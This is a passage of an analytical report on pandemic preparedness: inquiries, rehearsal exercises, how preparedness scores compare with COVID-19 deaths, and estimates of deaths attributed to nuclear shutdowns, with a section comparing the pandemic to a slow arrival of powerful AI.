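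The second report, in November 2025, was about the timing of decisions. *COVID verdict*, an article from the local news site NEN (2025), gives the report's conclusion in its headline as "too little, too late". Hallett also called February a lost month, and thought the lockdown of 23 March might have been shorter or unnecessary if ministers had brought in milder measures sooner.

The report also stated that modelling "has established" that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England. *Module 4 began with its Answers* (Craig and Jones, 2026) reports that the statistics regulator warned that this wording could mislead, and that the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definite. Craig and Jones are hostile to the inquiry, but their criticism on this point is fair. A model's estimate of deaths under a different policy is much less certain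 than a document showing what a minister knew on a given day. The documents show that ministers were slow, but not how many people died as a result.

Later reports cover what happened once the virus had spread. In *We coped, but only just* (March 2026), the inquiry said the health service "came close to collapse".

### Two rehearsals

Britain had rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic three years before COVID-19. In Exercise Cygnus, more than 950 people from government, the health service and local agencies spent three days in October 2016 practising their response to an outbreak that could kill up to 400,000 people. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. One of their concerns was whether care homes could take the patients that full hospitals needed to discharge.

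As part of the follow-up work, officials drafted an emergency law, which helped Parliament pass the Coronavirus Act quickly in March 2020. But in 2018 and 2019 the government moved staff away from pandemic planning to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. By June 2020 it had fully carried out only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, according to Britain's National Audit Office.

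Cygnus would have been incomplete preparation even if officials had carried out all 22. Its scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic, too late to contain the virus, so nobody practised stopping it. Alice, a smaller British exercise in February 2016, did involve a coronavirus, the one that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Participants discussed quarantine and protective equipment and asked for a briefing on how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak, but the exercise had little effect.

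The American rehearsal, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. Federal agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals responded to an imagined influenza virus that travellers had brought from China. In the scenario, it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants found that federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, that states didn't know how to request supplies, and that the country could not make enough masks and other equipment. The health department finished a draft report in October 2019. The first patients fell ill in Wuhan about two months later, so the United States had much less time to act on its findings than Britain did.

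But it had held similar exercises for two decades. Interviewed by Gilman (2020) in *Unprepared*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff gave two reasons why the exercises had achieved so little. An exercise produces recommendations, but somebody has to pay for them and keep them going for years. The government had ordered ventilators, for example, but never received them after one manufacturer bought another. Planners also prepared for the particular disease they had imagined. After a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, the United States bought millions of doses of smallpox vaccine. Its planning for bird flu left it with large stocks of antiviral drugs that had not been shown to work against the new coronavirus.

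### Taiwan and South Korea

Before COVID-19, Taiwan and South Korea had each experienced an outbreak of another coronavirus. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) reached Taiwan in 2003, and officials sealed a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside. In 2015, a returning traveller brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) to South Korea. It spread through hospitals that the government at first refused to name, and it killed 38 people. Both governments then changed their laws and institutions.

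| Place | Changes before 2020 | What officials did early in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | National command centre for epidemics; stronger quarantine powers; mask stockpiles; regular hospital drills | Checked passengers on flights from Wuhan from 31 December; activated the command structure on 20 January |
| South Korea | Fast approval of private companies' tests in an emergency; legal access to phone and card records for contact tracing; more disease investigators | Approved the first company's test on 4 February |

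Gilman says that Taiwan ranked every hospital on how well it did in the drills, which covered tracing patients and sharing out scarce resources. The planners were mainly worried about bird flu, but these skills were also useful against a coronavirus. In South Korea, about two dozen health officials held an exercise on 17 December 2019 about a family who caught an unknown pneumonia in China. They worked out how to identify the cause and develop a test, then did so for real a few weeks later.

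These cases suggest that rehearsals help when the same people later change laws, budgets or laboratory methods. They don't show that a bad outbreak makes a country learn. SARS killed 44 people in Canada, mostly around Toronto, and a public inquiry there recommended taking reasonable precautions without waiting for scientific proof. Ontario stockpiled about 55 million masks but let most expire and destroyed many. New Zealand contained COVID-19 in 2020 with almost no experience of SARS. New Zealand and Taiwan also had the advantage of being islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed.

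Experience could also mislead people. Lakoff thinks WHO used SARS as its model in January 2020 and therefore kept recommending containment. Isolating the sick was enough to stop SARS because people became infectious only some days after symptoms appeared. People can spread COVID-19 before they feel ill, so containment worked only in places that traced contacts very quickly or closed their borders.

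### Warnings that came to nothing

Inquiries rarely count the false alarms that came before a disaster. Before COVID-19, WHO had declared five international emergencies, its highest level of alert: influenza in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and Ebola again in 2019. Only the first became a pandemic, and it was mild enough that critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. None of the five had led to drastic measures in Europe, which may partly explain why so many governments waited in February 2020.

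The Independent Panel argued that officials should assume a new virus that causes respiratory infections is spreading between people unless evidence shows otherwise. That assumption would have been right for COVID-19 in 2020 but wrong for H7N9, a bird flu that infected about 1,500 people in China from 2013 and never spread readily from person to person.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how officials respond. If governments had ordered masks and developed a test after each warning, they would have wasted relatively little money on H7N9 and gained several weeks on COVID-19. Closing borders each time would have cost far more, and the public might have stopped believing the warnings. Officials faced the same choice in the 1976 swine flu campaign, between only making a vaccine and also giving it to people.

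### Krakovna's comparison with the gradual arrival of AI

Many AI researchers hope that powerful AI will arrive gradually, in a "slow takeoff", so that society has time to adjust. The researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be very fast, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now.

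Victoria Krakovna lists three advantages of slow takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), and argues that the world had all three with COVID-19 but mostly failed to use them.

1. **Learning from experience.** Weaker AI systems would cause problems that teach institutions how to handle stronger ones. Countries had learned from SARS, but most did not adapt those lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms.
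2. **Warning signs.** Experts had warned of such an outbreak for years, and Western governments had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing while the virus spread in China. Most didn't. Krakovna thinks they would do worse with AI, whose risks are less familiar and less tangible.
3. **Consensus.** People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, and anyone who wanted early action looked panicky. She expects people to go on calling the risks of AI overblown until it is too late.

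She concludes that slow takeoff may not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improve.

One objection from readers of the post was that most governments acted within about two months, which was too late for COVID-19 but would be quick in a slow takeoff lasting years. The Cygnus exercise weakens this objection, because Britain had more than three years to act on the exercise and didn't finish the work.

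Another objection was that developers can choose not to release a dangerous AI system, whereas governments can't choose which viruses appear. Krakovna answered that governments can make outbreaks less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory security. She is right, but the objection still has merit because developers control their own models much more directly than any government controls wildlife. That control only helps, though, if every developer with a dangerous system uses it.

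Some readers thought the pandemic resembled a sudden takeoff more than a gradual one, since the virus went from unknown to worldwide in weeks. Krakovna partly agreed, suggesting that the response during 2020 is evidence about a takeoff lasting months, while the years of neglect before it are evidence about a slower one. Her second and third advantages rest largely on evidence from early 2020, which is weaker evidence about slow takeoff than her post implies.

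One reader was more pessimistic than Krakovna and predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that dangerous systems would find human allies. Another pointed out that societies kept COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they might have been, so a crude extrapolation would predict a damaging but survivable AI crisis. That reader was not convinced by the extrapolation. It is weak because a virus doesn't try to defeat the people fighting it. Krakovna said the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only slightly.

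She later added evidence on both sides. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant in late 2020 because it didn't want to cancel Christmas. Canada and Britain banned travel over the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers similar to those they have faced before.

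Events in AI since then have also been mixed. OpenAI acted on warning signs when it tightened its controls and later held back its latest model. Several chief executives have also asked for regulation or a slower pace, so agreement among the people building AI has come earlier than one would expect from Krakovna's argument. The American government has so far responded with a voluntary accord. This is similar to February 2020, when most governments had been warned but waited to act.

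### Improvised responses

Chatham House, a British foreign policy think tank, compared COVID-19 with two other crises to see what might help in an AI emergency. The 2008 financial crisis led to new banking rules, partly because central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in a day, led Britain to reorganise its defences against hacking but produced few international rules. Chatham House calls the response to COVID-19 "improvised". WHO could not enforce anything, governments competed for vaccines, and people disagreed about where the virus came from and which experts to believe.

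Chatham House expects a crisis to produce lasting international rules when the harm is obvious, affects all the major powers about equally, and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. Chernobyl fits this description fairly well. The IAEA already existed, and within five months of the accident governments had adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that have them. For AI, Chatham House recommends building up government AI safety institutes and agreeing on procedures for sharing information before a crisis, since there will be no time to do so during one.

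This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Three crises are too few to show which of the conditions matters most, and COVID-19 badly hurt every major power without producing much cooperation. An AI accident could easily resemble COVID-19 in the ways that made cooperation hardest. Governments might argue about which country's model caused it, and each would have a reason to blame another.

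Akash Wasil makes a similar case for national planning in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*. He notes that the American government was paying for tests to detect dangerous abilities in AI models but had not decided what it would do if a model failed one. He proposes borrowing from the White House pandemic office, which Congress created to run drills, assign roles to agencies and advise the president directly. Wasil concedes that scientists understand viruses much better than AI models, and that AI could cause many kinds of emergency. An AI office could still practise the steps that most emergencies share, including who calls the president and who can order a company to shut down a model.

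### Whether institutions learned

People who work on pandemics talk about a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend freely during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards. The Independent Panel counted 16 reports by at least 11 commissions between the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19. Governments never carried out most of the reports' recommendations.

Vaccine research was an important exception. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to pay for early work on vaccines against likely threats. By 20 January 2020, when fewer than 600 cases were known worldwide, the coalition was already supporting vaccine projects at Moderna and Oxford University. A past disaster had led to a lasting institution that worked on a disease its founders had not foreseen.

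Sharma and colleagues think the cycle has continued since COVID-19, and that the public has moved from indifference to active resistance in many countries. They cite an estimate of a 20 per cent chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 within ten years. Funding has not matched that risk. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, but Congress did not approve it. The White House pandemic office that Wasil admired lost nearly all its staff in 2025. That August the health department cancelled almost $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had produced so quickly.

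Britain has done somewhat better. In autumn 2025 it ran a national exercise called Pegasus, which simulated an outbreak of an enterovirus instead of influenza. The inquiry had recommended an exercise of this size at least every three years. As with Cygnus, its value depends on what officials do with the results.

Governments also amended the International Health Regulations. The amendments, which took effect in September 2025, created a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". This addresses the confusion of early 2020, when many governments ignored the official emergency declaration and reacted only when WHO used the word "pandemic" six weeks later. It does less about the Panel's other complaints, and WHO still cannot enforce the rules. The United States rejected the amendments, and it left WHO in January 2026.

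WHO's member states adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025. Chatham House points out that the agreement's guidance on sharing vaccines fairly and paying for preparedness is either missing or not binding. Negotiators left the hardest question, how to share virus samples and the products developed to fight them, to an annex they had yet to write. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous viruses. Participating drug companies would set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. Poorer countries want those supplies guaranteed before they share samples, while countries with large drug industries want fewer conditions on the companies.

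Negotiators were due to finish the annex by May 2026, but it is still incomplete. No country can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

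## Preparedness scores compared with COVID-19 deaths

An inquiry can explain why one country's plan failed, but researchers have to compare many countries to learn whether those with better plans generally had fewer deaths. COVID-19 was an unusually good opportunity to do this, because preparedness scores for nearly every country had been published about two months before WHO learned of the outbreak.

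### The two main scores

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security charity in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index on 24 October 2019. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries designed it. Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit then used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions fall into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, keeping international commitments, and the "risk environment", which includes how well the government works and how vulnerable the population is.

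Each country received a score out of 100. The average was 40.2, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), and even rich countries averaged about 52. The table shows the five highest-scoring countries and two others, with the COVID-19 deaths each had reported by 15 May 2020.

| Rank in 2019 | Country | Score | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million |
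|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 83.5 | 260 |
| 2 | United Kingdom | 77.9 | 495 |
| 3 | Netherlands | 75.6 | 326 |
| 4 | Australia | 75.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Canada | 75.3 | 145 |
| 9 | South Korea | 70.2 | 5 |
| 35 | New Zealand | 54.0 | 4 |

Taiwan, which had reformed its defences after SARS, has no score, because the index covers only parties to the International Health Regulations.

The other main score comes from WHO's Joint External Evaluation, which began in 2016. A country volunteers, and outside experts help assess it in 19 areas, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues describe 48 indicators, each marked from 1 to 5, where 4 means the country has demonstrated the capacity. By May 2022, 116 countries had completed an evaluation, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool*. WHO designed the marks to measure each country's progress over time,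 not to compare countries, but researchers have averaged them into a score out of 100 and used it to compare countries.

The two scores mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.82 on a scale from −1 (a perfect opposite) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect match).

### The first comparisons

In May 2020, *Rethinking pandemic preparation*, a letter to a medical journal by Aitken, Chin and colleagues, reported that the index predicted the burden of COVID-19 "but in the opposite direction". Larger studies soon found much the same.

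*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO evaluation, so countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths. After the researchers allowed for age, neither score made a detectable difference, while each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths. They also looked at how quickly 26 countries found their first case. The risk of infected travellers arriving from China explained most of the variation once they excluded Nepal as an outlier, and the scores explained very little.

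*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly wealthy countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries as of 15 May 2020, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand came first, the United States 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands last. The correlation between this ranking and the index's was −0.41. The method was crude, and some of the data were clearly wrong. New Zealand's recovery rate was 124 per cent, and Britain's was under half of one per cent, presumably because records were missing. But Britain also came 33rd on deaths alone, so it would still have ranked low with better data on recoveries.

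The pattern lasted into the autumn. *Explaining covid-19 performance*, an analysis in the BMJ, found a correlation of 0.35 between index scores and death rates on 19 October 2020.

Many commentators concluded that the rankings had been worthless. Patel and Sridhar (2021), in *Toward better pandemic preparedness*, pointed out that the top-ranked United States had had more than 700,000 deaths, the most of any country. Britain, ranked second, had seven times the 20,000 deaths that its chief scientific adviser had said would be a good outcome. The American total partly reflects the country's large population, but the death rate was also high. Mahajan (2021), in *Casualties of preparedness*, argued that better indicators would not have helped, because the index was based on too narrow an idea of health security, centred on technical equipment for detecting new diseases.

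### How a safer country can report more deaths

Comparing reported deaths can make a well-prepared country look worse than it was, because rich countries tend to have older populations and better records of deaths. In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each have a million people. Country A is better prepared, and at every age its people are half as likely to die of the virus as people in country B.

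| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 800,000 | 960,000 |
| People aged 65 or over | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people under 65 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people aged 65 or over | 10 | 20 |
| Actual deaths | 200 + 2,000 = 2,200 | 480 + 800 = 1,280 |
| Share of deaths that officials record | All | A quarter |
| Reported deaths | 2,200 | 320 |

Country A reports almost seven times as many deaths as country B. With B's unreported deaths included, A still has 1.7 times as many, because it has five times as many old people.

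To correct for age, a researcher can work out how many people would have died in B if its people had faced A's risks:

960,000 × 0.00025 + 40,000 × 0.01 = 640

B actually had 1,280 deaths, twice that number, so the calculation gives the true difference in risk. The first studies compared figures like those in the bottom row, although some partly adjusted for age.

### Correcting for age and missing deaths

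Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made both corrections for 183 countries. For missing deaths, they used excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, whatever their recorded cause. Their figures for 2020 and 2021 came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle. They corrected for age as in the example, with the United States as the reference country:

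ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at American rates for each age group

Before the researchers adjusted for age, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was slightly positive, at 0.11. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. With income held constant, the ratio of a country's excess deaths to the number it would have had at American rates was 0.21 lower for each additional five points on the index. The researchers mainly used the index's 2021 edition, which its makers had revised during the pandemic, but the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results.

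*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), another paper by members of the same team, estimated that rich countries had recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, compared with 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Countries with higher preparedness scores recorded more of their deaths, even after the researchers allowed for income. Before vaccines were available, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with about 3 per cent more reported deaths. When the researchers added unrecorded deaths, the same difference in score was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and with 10 per cent fewer when they also adjusted for age.

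These results call for caution because the relationship disappeared when the 2023 team replaced IHME's figures with excess-death estimates from WHO or The Economist. In countries with low scores, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Many of those countries do not register deaths reliably, so all three groups fill the gaps with statistical models, and nobody knows whose estimates are most accurate. If a model assumes that countries with weak health systems had more deaths, that assumption could produce part of the relationship.

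The 2023 result was also statistically borderline. Because the team tested 57 measures, it required a p-value below 0.0009. A p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a pattern this strong if there were no real relationship. After the adjustment for income, the overall score's p-value was 0.0015, above the threshold, although the paper's margin of error excludes zero. Three of the paper's authors worked at NTI, which helps produce the index.

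In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a *Lancet* study of 177 countries up to September 2021, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) found no meaningful link between scores on the index or the WHO evaluation and either how many people caught the virus or the share of infected people who died. They allowed for factors such as age, income and altitude, and adjusted for unreported deaths. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but did well on both outcomes. The researchers concluded that a high score had been neither sufficient nor necessary for success.

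### Trust and corruption

Bollyky and colleagues found stronger links with trust. Infection rates were lower in countries where more people said that most others can be trusted, and in countries with more trust in government or less corruption. The researchers calculated that, if trust caused the difference, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40 per cent of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent. Infected people were no less likely to die in countries with more trust, so any benefit came from preventing infection.

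This could happen if people who trust officials follow advice on distancing and vaccines, and people who trust their neighbours expect them to do the same. Among richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, those with more trust had vaccinated more people. Travel also fell more in less corrupt countries.

The 40 per cent figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast. Low trust tends to go with inequality and corruption, and any of the three could be the cause. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after seeing how their government handled the pandemic, and a good response may have increased trust as well as resulted from it. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found lower mortality where people had more confidence in government, but no clear link between mortality and trust in medical advice.

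Trust would be hard to build into a preparedness plan because it may take decades to persuade people that their neighbours are honest, whereas a government can buy masks in a year.

### Why the studies disagree

The *Lancet* study and the 2023 paper are the hardest pair to reconcile, because both used IHME's estimates and both corrected for age. One difference is that the 2023 paper measured excess mortality, which includes people who died because hospitals were full or clinics had closed. In the *Lancet* study, Bollyky and colleagues tried to isolate deaths from the virus. If preparation mainly kept ordinary health care running, the benefit would appear only in the 2023 paper's results.

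The *Lancet* study also differs in needing an estimate of infections, which is even less certain than an estimate of deaths. Its estimate for Afghanistan was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a range from 507 to 1,111. Errors that large can hide a real relationship. Splitting the outcome into infections and deaths per infection also makes a modest benefit harder to detect, since a country might have done only slightly better on each.

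Timing also affects the results. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed Britain and the larger European Union countries. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per capita. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, with higher scores going with lower death rates. The early figures may partly reflect how soon the virus reached well-connected countries. By mid-2021 vaccines were reducing deaths, so some of the high-scoring countries' later advantage may have come from being able to buy vaccines early.

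New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries. An island can keep a virus out by closing its border, even if its laboratories are poor.

The index may also have measured wealth and competent government more than preparation for a pandemic. In the 2023 paper, the risk environment had the strongest correlation with mortality of the six categories, at −0.59, and was the only one still correlated with it when WHO's and The Economist's figures were used. Rehearsing response plans had a correlation of only −0.12, and emergency operations −0.03.

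*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found more evidence for this explanation in 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which avoid most of the guesswork about missing deaths. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. Smaller groups make any link harder to detect, and countries with complete records are mostly fairly rich. Still, the result suggests that the score distinguished rich countries from poorer ones better than it distinguished countries of similar wealth.

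### Capacity on paper and in use

The index's makers describe it as an inventory of resources and plans, and never meant it to predict how governments would behave. That is a fair defence, but it also limits what anyone should infer from a high score. Britain ranked first in the world for rapid response despite its influenza-only strategy. The United States ranked second despite the confusion that the Crimson Contagion exercise had exposed among its agencies, so the exercise gave better warning of what would go wrong than the ranking did.

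A country can also fail to use the capacity it has. The United States had excellent laboratories, but official rules slowed the introduction of tests in early 2020, and states then adopted different policies. A questionnaire about laboratories would not have revealed either problem.

Preparedness did not necessarily fail. Preparation could have saved lives in every country and still have had little correlation with death rates, if differences in leadership, geography and trust mattered more. The comparisons cannot show how many Americans would have died with worse laboratories and no stockpiles. The average score was 40, so the pandemic tested mostly poor preparation. It is also uncertain whether preparation worked, because the favourable results depend heavily on IHME's estimates and may partly reflect good government in general. The evidence is strongest against using the scores to predict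 which rich countries would cope best.

### Scores for AI companies and governments

Similar scores now exist for AI. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades leading companies on areas such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, and no company got better than a C+ in 2025. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, ranks governments on their readiness to use AI in public services, not on their readiness for an AI accident. No one appears to have published a test of whether companies or countries with better scores on either index went on to have fewer serious incidents.

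Without such a test, a high grade is evidence that a company has written policies and says it follows them. The same is true of a company's own published safety framework. Such documents may still be useful because outsiders can check whether the company keeps its promises, but nobody has shown that the documents predict safety.

Testing the grades would have the same problems as the COVID-19 studies. A company that looks hard for incidents and reports them would seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look, as country A did in the example. A company with more users or more capable models would have more opportunities for accidents, much as a country with an older population had more people at risk. Researchers would have to set the grades in advance, get someone other than the companies to count incidents, and adjust for how widely people use each model and for what purposes.

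Even then, METR counted only twelve companies with written safety policies, and comparisons of more than 170 countries have not settled the question for pandemics. For now, testing particular claims would be more informative. If a company says it can shut down a misbehaving model within an hour, an outside evaluator could ask for an unannounced drill and time it.

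## Estimates of lives saved and lost by caution

Inquiries and preparedness scores do not show how many people a guardrail saved, or how many died because of it. Researchers estimate this with a subtraction:

deaths prevented = deaths expected without the policy − deaths that occurred

The number of lives a policy saved is the number of deaths expected without it minus the number that occurred. A negative result means that the policy caused more deaths than it prevented. Statisticians can count the deaths that occurred, at least roughly. Nobody can observe the deaths that would have occurred without the policy, so researchers estimate them from a computer model, from places with a different policy, or from the trend before the policy began. The choice of method can affect the result more than the data do. Two well-known estimates of the deaths prevented by European restrictions in spring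 2020 are 3.1 million and 6,000.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

The argument that fear of nuclear power kills people starts from the dangers of the alternatives. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, compiled the most cited figures. The figures are for deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

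| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

For nuclear power, Ritchie adds 433 deaths from Chernobyl to 2,314 from Fukushima, almost all of the latter due to the evacuation, and divides by all the nuclear electricity the world produced between 1965 and 2021:

(433 + 2,314) / 96,876 = 0.03

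The Chernobyl figure is the disputed part, because researchers can only calculate most of the cancer deaths, usually by applying LNT to small doses received by millions of people. Replacing the 433 with other estimates changes the result as follows:

| Estimate of Chernobyl's eventual toll | Deaths | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2006, for the most contaminated parts of three countries | 9,000 | 0.12 |
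| Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, 2006, for all of Europe | 16,000 | 0.19 |
| Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, 2006, upper figure, worldwide | 60,000 | 0.64 |
| Alexey Yablokov and colleagues, 2009, worldwide | 985,000 | 10.2 |

Few specialists accept the last estimate, which attributes to radiation many deaths that probably had other causes, including the turmoil after the Soviet Union collapsed. Even if it were correct, nuclear power's death rate would be less than half of coal's. Nuclear power would be safer than gas unless Chernobyl killed more than about 270,000 people.

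The 16,000 figure is fairer to compare with coal than the 433 figure. Death certificates don't attribute deaths to power stations, so the coal figure is also estimated by multiplying small risks by large populations. When both are estimated this way, coal is about 130 times as deadly as nuclear power.

These rates are averages over past production, and they do not show what happens when a particular reactor closes. Replacing it with coal causes deaths, but almost none occur if wind replaces it. The coal figure comes from European plants, and dirtier plants elsewhere kill more people.

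### Germany after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, Germany immediately shut almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) uses a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records of which power plants were running, to estimate which would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The phase-out cost society an estimated €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

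Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes an early version of the study, which had a higher estimate of $12 billion a year. Over 70 per cent of that came from 1,100 extra deaths, at about $7.6 million per death. The number of deaths is plausible. German nuclear output fell by about 40 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2012, and replacing all of it with coal, at 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, would kill about 1,000 people a year.

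The cost in euros is less certain because it depends on the price put on a death. Air pollution mostly kills older people, so an economist who values years of life instead of lives would get a smaller total. Supporters of the phase-out argue that it led Germany to build wind and solar power faster. If so, a comparison that assumes Germany would have built them just as fast anyway overstates the harm.

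Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the policy closed ten reactors at the lowest estimated cost, €3 billion a year, or €0.3 billion per reactor, and that an accident on the scale of Fukushima costs €150 billion. The closures pay for themselves only if each reactor's yearly chance of such an accident is at least

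0.3 / 150 = 1 in 500

The world's reactors have suffered severe core damage about once every 4,000 reactor-years, an eighth of that rate. To justify the policy, a German minister would have had to assume both that German reactors were about as dangerous as the world average and that an accident near a German city would cost several times as much as Fukushima.

### Japan's electricity bills

Japan's reactors also stopped, and within about a year almost none were running. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, examined the effect on electricity bills instead of air pollution. Imported fuel raised electricity prices, especially in regions that had relied most on nuclear power. People used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The study estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28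 per cent of Japan's population.

Its abstract said that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. That claim needs an extra step. Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of the research, gives 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, or 1,362 in all, which is slightly more than the deaths in the 21 cities. The shutdown becomes deadlier only if the cities' experience applies to the whole country:

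1,280 / 0.28 = about 4,600

The estimate may not apply because many rural homes in Japan burn kerosene for heat, so a higher electricity price matters less to them in winter. The study's journal version is *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021). Its abstract reported the deaths in cold weather but no longer compared them with the accident's toll.

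The researchers also had to separate the effect of price from that of the government's campaign to save electricity, which began at the same time and was probably strongest where supplies were tightest. But they left out deaths from the extra air pollution, so the shutdown's full toll could be higher than they estimated.

Most of the deaths attributed to the accident were caused by the evacuation, a precaution that killed about nine times as many people as radiation was projected to kill. Many of the dead were frail patients whom officials had hurriedly moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. In 2017 a British team led by the risk researcher Philip Thomas concluded that the radiation had not justified relocating anyone for the long term. Officials could not have known this in the first days, when they had no idea how much radiation would escape, but they could have known it long before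 most people were allowed home.

### The reactors nobody built after Chernobyl

By far the largest estimate is in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024). They estimate that the world lost 318 million years of life because Chernobyl discouraged new nuclear plants. This figure counts life years rather than deaths, so a person who dies ten years early adds ten to it.

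The calculation has two parts. First, the researchers estimated that each democracy added 0.301 fewer plants a year after Chernobyl than it would have otherwise:

0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years = 389 plants

Second, they used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 to estimate how haze changed in the nearest city when a plant opened. In the estimate they used, which leaves out China, haze fell by about a fifth. They converted this into a fall in fine-particle pollution, then into a gain in life expectancy, and multiplied by the number of people nearby to get 816,058 life years per plant.

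Both parts probably produce figures that are much too high. The estimate of 389 missing plants, 173 of them in the United States, assumes that building would have continued at its earlier pace. But American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, eight years before Chernobyl, when demand was already falling short of forecasts. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) calls the accident just one factor.

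The figure of 816,058 life years per plant is also hard to reconcile with the death rates for coal. A large plant with two reactors makes about 16 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaced coal, it would prevent about 390 deaths a year, which would save 3,900 life years if each death took ten years of life. At that rate, the plant would have to run for more than 200 years to reach the figure. Part of the explanation may be that the conversion to life expectancy assumes people breathe the cleaner air all their lives, whereas many of the missing plants would have opened only recently.

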